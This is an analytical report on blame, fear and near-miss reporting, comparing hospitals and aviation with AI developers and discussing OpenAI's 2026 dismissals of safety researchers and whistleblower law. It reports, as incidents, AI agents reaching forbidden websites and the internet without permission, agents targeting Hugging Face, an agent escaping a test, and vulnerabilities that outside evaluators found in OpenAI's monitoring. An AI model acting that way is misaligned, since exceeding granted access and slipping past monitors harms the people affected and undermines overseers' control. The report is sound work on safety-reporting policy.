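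Another participant recalled that three colleagues were prosecuted after an incident on the ground, even though an internal inquiry had cleared them, and said that reporting "simply stopped" overnight. The participant thought this was in 1989, but the details closely match a case at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in December 1998, when an airliner had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. According to accounts of the Schiphol case, controllers' reports fell by about half. If that is right, the case is stronger evidence of how prosecution affects reporting than anything from the Vaught or Bawa-Garba cases, because it concerns actual reports.

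Vijayan's comparison of the two industries is less reliable because the participants came from her own network and she asked the two groups different questions. She asked laboratory workers whether they associated reporting with fear, but asked aviation workers how their industry rewarded and supported reporting. Aviation workers also had a legal duty to report. Even they had cautionary tales, and one had heard of new cabin crew who repeatedly reported fatigue, had their probation extended and lost their jobs.

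### Time, feedback and doubt

People may also keep quiet because reporting seems pointless. When Evans and her colleagues surveyed doctors and nurses in South Australia before their trial, both groups chose lack of feedback most often as a barrier to reporting (58 per cent of doctors and 62 per cent of nurses). In Denmark, a 2006 evaluation of the hospital law found that 16 per cent of doctors and 20 per cent of nurses had not reported incidents because they doubted that the system could prevent future ones. Vijayan's laboratory workers complained of complicated paperwork, and one said that a report typically led to an email with new rules instead of a discussion of why the incident had happened.

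Staff may not realise that an event is worth reporting. American inspectors found harmful events in patients' records, and staff had not thought they should report 62 per cent of them, so a promise of immunity would not have produced those reports.

Denmark is the best evidence that protection alone is not enough. Nine years after its hospital law took effect, researchers estimated that staff in one emergency department reported only 4 per cent of incidents. The inequality helps to explain the low rate. If the engineer's near miss had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming to light, silence would cost her $60. Even if her employer promised never to discipline anyone, she would have no selfish reason to spend $200 worth of time on a form. Shortening the form to five minutes would do more to encourage reporting than that promise.

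Blame may still matter, because people may find it easier to tell a researcher that the form was too long than to admit they were afraid. The explanations also overlap, since a manager who punishes people is unlikely to be good at thanking them for reports or explaining what changed. In the 2025 NHS survey, 61 per cent of staff said they received feedback about changes made in response to reports, close to the share who thought the organisation was fair.

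Researchers could separate these causes by giving some teams a short reporting form, others guaranteed feedback, others protection from discipline, and others a combination. They could then plant harmless faults in each team's work. Because they would know how many faults they had planted, they could measure the share each team reported as well as the number.

### What this means for the five positions

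The measured evidence for blameless review is that reports rose in South Australia and Denmark when employers or lawmakers offered more protection along with other changes. Because the changes came together, we can only infer that the protection caused much of the rise. Nobody has measured whether ruling out all punishment produces more reports than ruling out most of it, and the American aviation programme suggests that ruling out all of it may not be necessary.

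That programme is more encouraging for supporters of culpability tests, because it states its exceptions in advance. But NHS trusts have had a just culture guide since 2018, and the share of staff who expect fair treatment has hardly changed since 2022. Trusts may have ignored the guide, but a test probably encourages reporting only when staff can predict its result. For example, an employer could promise not to discipline anyone for an inadvertent near miss that they report within ten days.

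Prosecuting individuals carries the clearest risk of reducing reports, and the fall in reports after the Schiphol case is the closest thing to a measurement of this effect. Milder penalties may be less harmful. If a hospital's own audits detect when doctors don't wash their hands, a doctor gains nothing by withholding a report, so penalties for repeated lapses should have little effect on reporting, though nobody seems to have tested this. An employer can also penalise concealment more than error, as one airline in Vijayan's study did by reprimanding people who failed to report.

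No study described here measured whether staff report more when executives take the blame. Knowing that investigators will look first at the deadline might reassure an engineer. But an executive who expects to be punished has a reason to discourage reports, and more power than the engineer to do so. Organisations can hide incidents too, as the construction firms did when they left most of their injuries out of the official logs. This suggests that reports should go to someone outside the executive's control, just as pilots send theirs to NASA instead of the FAA.

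Researchers have measured a fall in fear under a restorative approach on the Gold Coast, but not a resulting rise in near-miss reports. The approach may also help less with near misses, because they often leave no injured party to meet. The person who reported the near miss most likely needs to hear what happened to the report. An employer can tell them under any of the five positions, but the surveys suggest that many still don't.

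## Do findings from hospitals hold at AI developers?

Almost all the evidence on blame and reporting comes from hospitals, airlines, laboratories and building sites. No AI developer seems to have published how many near misses its staff noticed and what share they reported. Fear of blame probably discourages reporting at AI developers too, because engineers can also lose their jobs and can keep quiet about mistakes. But the size of the effect could be quite different, since AI work changes the consequences of both reporting a mistake and hiding it.

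### How the work differs

A nurse who reports an error often made it herself. At an AI developer, an AI agent usually takes the last step before the harm, so an engineer can report that it reached a forbidden website without admitting a mistake of her own. This should increase reporting, but the advantage disappears when somebody asks who left the website accessible, and it doesn't help an engineer who discovers that she chose the wrong setting. A developer should therefore expect more reports of strange model behaviour than of mistakes in setting up the machines the models run on.

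Logs and automated monitors also encourage reporting, because they make it riskier to stay silent. In the earlier example, reporting was the better choice for the engineer if the chance of discovery was at least about 4 per cent. The chance might well be higher than that at a developer that routinely searched all its logs.

However, logs mostly record what agents do. Unless someone wrote it down, they would not show that a team saw something odd in May and told nobody, or why a responder thought a run could continue. Monitors also miss things. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in July and August 2026 and found vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched those that affected live systems, but METR had not checked the patches. Staff may also report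 less if they assume that a monitor has already flagged the problem.

Researchers could still use logs to count the events that nobody reported, which they can rarely do in hospitals. If a search of one year's logs found 50 cases of agents reaching the internet without permission, and staff had reported 12 of them, the reporting rate would be 24 per cent. A developer could measure this rate before and after it changed its policy on blame.

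Secrecy agreements discourage reporting, at least to outsiders. In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. OpenAI had also asked departing staff to promise not to disparage it or risk losing shares they had already earned. VentureBeat reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, chose to give up such shares so that he could criticise the company. Press reports put their value at about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

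Shares have a less obvious effect on whether the engineer reports a near miss. Suppose she would lose $1 million in shares if the company dismissed her. If reporting her mistake carried a 1 per cent chance of dismissal, her expected loss would be $10,000. But she could also lose the shares if the company caught her hiding the mistake, so they discourage her from reporting it only if she thinks reporting is more likely than concealment to get her dismissed. Shares more clearly discourage her from exposing somebody else's failings, because employers rarely dismiss people for staying quiet about those.

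AI staff have no licensing body, which could make them either more or less willing to report than hospital staff. RaDonda Vaught lost her licence and could no longer work as a nurse, whereas an engineer dismissed by one AI developer can apply to another. But AI staff also have no professional regulator that could require them to speak up and give them a standard to cite when an employer wants silence. Only a few companies do the most advanced work, so someone with a reputation for leaking could also struggle to find another job. The overall effect on the reporting of near misses is probably small, because near misses rarely reach a licensing body even where one exists.

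New rules reduce reporting because people can't report events they don't recognise as reportable. American hospital staff often failed to recognise harmful events even though hospitals had been collecting reports for years. OpenAI was still adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour in August 2026. Employees also can't easily predict how a company will treat an honest report until it has dealt with a few.

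The risk of lawsuits also discourages people from reporting problems, especially in writing. Since 2005, American hospitals have been able to send safety reports to "patient safety organizations", and federal law generally keeps those reports out of court, though the facts in a patient's medical record remain available. AI developers have no equivalent protection, and OpenAI received subpoenas from two state attorneys general within about six weeks. An engineer who writes "I should have checked" in an internal review may worry about who will eventually read it. Her employer could route the review through its lawyers to make it harder for courts to obtain, but then fewer colleagues would learn from it.

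These differences suggest that AI developers could be better than hospitals at finding out what their systems did, but no better at finding out what their people noticed and decided, which is where the hospital evidence on fear is most relevant.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the company behind it.

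One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood the state of the reactor, and they received much of the blame.

In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. Uber had recently reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, and its software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the driver,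 who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver was partly at fault and so wasn't an innocent scapegoat. Elish's idea is more useful for asking whether someone's share of the blame matches their share of control. On-call staff at AI developers are in a similar position to the safety driver. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, a single responder judging the work of hundreds of agents could look responsible for everything that happens next, even if she lacked the information needed to decide. The rule is fair to her only if she also gets enough information, a second responder and real authority to stop the run.

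The opposite risk is that everyone blames the model. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot fully predict what they will do and so cannot fairly take the blame for all of it. This may be true of a particular action, such as the agents' targeting of Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI chose. But people did choose the agents' tasks, what behaviour to reward in training, what access to give the agents and how closely to watch them. A developer can be responsible for running an unpredictable system without adequate safeguards even if it could not have predicted the result.

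So far, public accounts of the 2026 incidents have leaned towards blaming the model. OpenAI and Anthropic described their models' reasoning in much more detail than their employees' reasoning, and neither publicly blamed a front-line employee. This spares staff from public blame for failures they had little control over, and may make them more willing to report a model's misbehaviour. But if the company responds to every report only by changing the model, it will learn little about understaffed shifts or ignored warnings, and staff may conclude that there is no point in mentioning them.

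### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. The company disciplined all three over how they handled information, and it has not accused any of them of causing or mishandling the breach. The case is relevant here because other staff may have drawn conclusions from it.

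When the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. OpenAI also said that the three broke its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a statement on 9 October, it called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that it concerned "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI has not published the policies it relied on or described what any of the three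 did.

The researchers gave their own accounts in posts on X and in a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the inquiry. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

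Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by humans. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denies leaking any. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

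Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The executive had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it. The department did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

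In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also deny leaking details of model designs that would be harder to monitor to *The Information*, a technology news site. They ask OpenAI to bring in outside auditors as it promised, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, reaffirm its open culture, and set clear rules on working with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

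On 22 October the *Wall Street Journal* published more details, which EconoTimes summarised. OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had helped investigate the breach. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that OpenAI had not approved for such use. The company said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers' letter does not mention Signal.

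Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but people also use them to limit what a thief could read on a stolen phone. They make it harder for either the researchers or OpenAI to prove whether the researchers shared anything improper.

### How strong is each side's case?

OpenAI has good reasons to control who sees its model designs. A rival or a foreign government could use them, and even a well-meaning outsider can be hacked. The company was also worried about internal threats. Police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). That case concerned someone else, but it may help explain why the company took these violations so seriously. Privacy and the risk of a lawsuit could explain why OpenAI has published so few details.

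OpenAI could still have given the researchers written reasons and a chance to reply. If their accounts are right, it did neither. For example, they write that the company never asked them about rumours that they had shared a board-level memo. A record of the reasons and replies would help an employer that later has to defend its decision as much as it would help the employees.

The crucial question is whether clear rules existed. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but the researchers write that the inquiry was without precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". A manager applying the NHS guide could easily reach different answers for the three. Wang's account, if accurate, describes an accident that was caused by a known IT fault and promptly reported. Dismissing someone for that would be very hard to reconcile with just culture. But OpenAI alleges repeated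 violations, so the incident she describes may not be the whole case against her.

Wang also wrote that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. The closest precedent is probably OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He later said that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers, which he considered normal at the time. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his dismissal. Two disputes do not establish a pattern of retaliation. But both were about what staff may share with outside researchers, so OpenAI had more than two years after Aschenbrenner's dismissal to make clear what was allowed.

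Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. They note that the dismissals came days after the company's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to outside evaluation. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it is not evidence of motive. Koch, Turner and Scorah also support AI whistleblowers, and they could not know what information the three dismissed staff members had shared.

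The effect on reporting is equally uncertain. The three had already left when they described their colleagues as afraid, and no published figures show whether staff reported fewer problems afterwards. Their claim is plausible, because people respond to what they believe about a case, as British doctors did after Hadiza Bawa-Garba's conviction. A responder who hears that someone lost his job after talking to investigators might be more guarded the next time METR asks what happened, whether or not she knows that the official reason was information handling.

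The researchers feared that OpenAI would stop working with METR, but it has not. METR is one of the company's embedded assessors, which work under different terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. OpenAI's protocol for employees' discussions with assessors gives staff an approved way to talk to outsiders, which is roughly what the researchers had asked for. If the protocol is clear enough, it could protect staff better than a general promise of openness.

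### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected AI company staff whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, that it is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law's transparency rules. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons.

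These protections are narrow. "Catastrophe" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An open internet connection that an engineer closes the next morning would probably not qualify. Employees of a contractor such as Irregular are not covered, and an infrastructure engineer whose job description does not mention safety may not be either. The transparency rules offer another route, since a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. But staff can use that route only if the framework makes a commitment specific enough for the developer to violate.

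The biggest gap in legal protection concerns disclosures to private outsiders. According to Nolan, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that California law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private groups or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Greg Casar, the member of Congress who had earlier questioned OpenAI about its incidents, nevertheless said that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers and promised to demand an explanation. On the facts available then, Bullock's legal point was stronger, though he noted that a lawful dismissal can still be wrong.

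Employees have a practical reason to approach outside experts, who may understand a strange result better than an attorney general's office would. But a law that protected disclosure to any private group would also protect an employee who gave model designs to an organisation with poor security. Legislators could instead protect disclosures to a short list of evaluators who meet security standards and have no financial stake in a rival developer.

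A pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the House has a matching version. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect them when they report a serious danger to the public even if no law has been broken. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and an employer could not use a contract to remove these rights. But the bill covers only reports to regulators, Congress or the employer, so reports to private safety groups would still be unprotected.

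The EU's whistleblower rules offer more protection, but little of it extends to someone employed in San Francisco. Since August 2026 the rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and in limited circumstances they protect people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report.

These whistleblower laws protect people who accuse their employer. None was designed for the most common near miss, in which someone reports her own mistake. Under SB 53, a company that punished an engineer after she reported leaving a connection open could argue that it was punishing the mistake and not the report. Developers can close this gap themselves with a promise similar to aviation's waiver, which protects people who report their own mistakes.

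### Channels inside the companies

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the Act. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its response. It must also share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. If companies provide the required updates, these employees should get better feedback than many hospital staff do.

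Some developers had already made similar promises. In 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, committed the company to creating an anonymous process for reporting breaches of the policy and to protecting people who used it from retaliation. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same year and added a process for reporting safety issues in September 2026. These channels were built mainly for complaints about the company. An engineer who wants to report a wrong setting needs something closer to a one-page form that goes to the people who can fix it.

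Most companies' published safety frameworks contain little about staff raising concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Eight of the 12 scored 10 per cent or lower on speak-up culture, meaning commitments that help staff to raise concerns without fear. Overall scores were also low, from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

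Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework may not reflect what a company does, and that scoring involved judgement. A developer could have an excellent reporting policy in its staff handbook and score nothing for it. The result shows that the eight companies have made few public promises on the subject that anyone can hold them to, but not that their staff are afraid. Under SB 53, a promise in the framework would carry legal weight, whereas one in a handbook might not, so a company that leaves the subject out of its framework avoids that commitment.

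The best way to find out whether staff are afraid would be to ask them, but there seems to be no published survey of AI developers' staff comparable to the NHS one. Open letters are a poor substitute for a survey. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in 2026 for slower development of the most advanced AI. This suggests that many felt able to take a position on a political question, but signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is easier than telling a manager that you misread an alert.

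Developers could use the NHS questions almost word for word. If an outside organisation ran the survey, kept the answers confidential and published results by company, outsiders could see whether more or fewer than 59 per cent of staff thought their employer treated people involved in errors fairly. Repeating the survey each year would show whether events like the October dismissals changed staff opinion, though it is too late to get a baseline from before those dismissals.

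### Designs for near-miss reporting

Researchers have begun to work out what a reporting system for the whole AI industry might look like. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, dams, medicines and healthcare. They reduce the design of a reporting system to seven choices:

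1. whether its purpose is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable
2. who submits reports and who receives them
3. whether it covers safety, security or people's rights
4. how close an event must come to causing harm
5. whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
6. who, if anyone, knows the reporter's name
7. what the recipient does with a report, such as sharing it or starting an audit

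A reporting system's purpose largely determines the rest of its design. Wei and Heim found that few systems are meant to provide both learning and accountability, because the two usually require opposite designs. People will not volunteer reports to an agency that might fine them for what they reveal. Wei and Heim propose separate systems, for instance a voluntary one modelled on aviation and another that lets members of the public report harms and prompts regulators to audit the company. Bills in Congress have also proposed voluntary reporting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency.

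For AI near misses, this suggests keeping compulsory reports to regulators for serious incidents and adding a confidential, voluntary system for everything else. The voluntary system should accept reports from several kinds of people, because one person rarely sees the whole event. In aviation, an estimated 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation supplied 7 per cent of the reports in its database and added details to another 7 per cent from elsewhere. A system for AI incidents could take reports from developers' staff, contractors and the people whose computers the agents reached. In Anthropic's evaluation incidents, for example, Anthropic and its contractor each held part of the information.

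Confidentiality would be harder to protect at AI developers than in aviation. Once NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, thousands of people could have written it. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so if a report described an agent escaping from a particular kind of test, readers might be able to identify the company, and the date might let them identify the engineer. The organisation collecting the reports could combine those from several developers and publish the patterns a few months later. If other developers needed an urgent warning, it could describe the technical weakness to them immediately and withhold how someone found it.

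Whoever receives the reports should have no power to fine the companies and should not depend on them for money. AISI has the technical knowledge and is not a regulator, though an American company may hesitate to report its mistakes to a foreign government. An American equivalent would probably need a law, like the one for hospitals, that keeps voluntary reports out of court.

Developers would also have to change their confidentiality rules. Most of these rules allow a developer to dismiss an engineer for leaking if she sends a near-miss report to an outside body, and California law might not protect her. Her contract would need to name the recipient, list the technical details she must leave out, and state that a report within those limits does not breach confidentiality.
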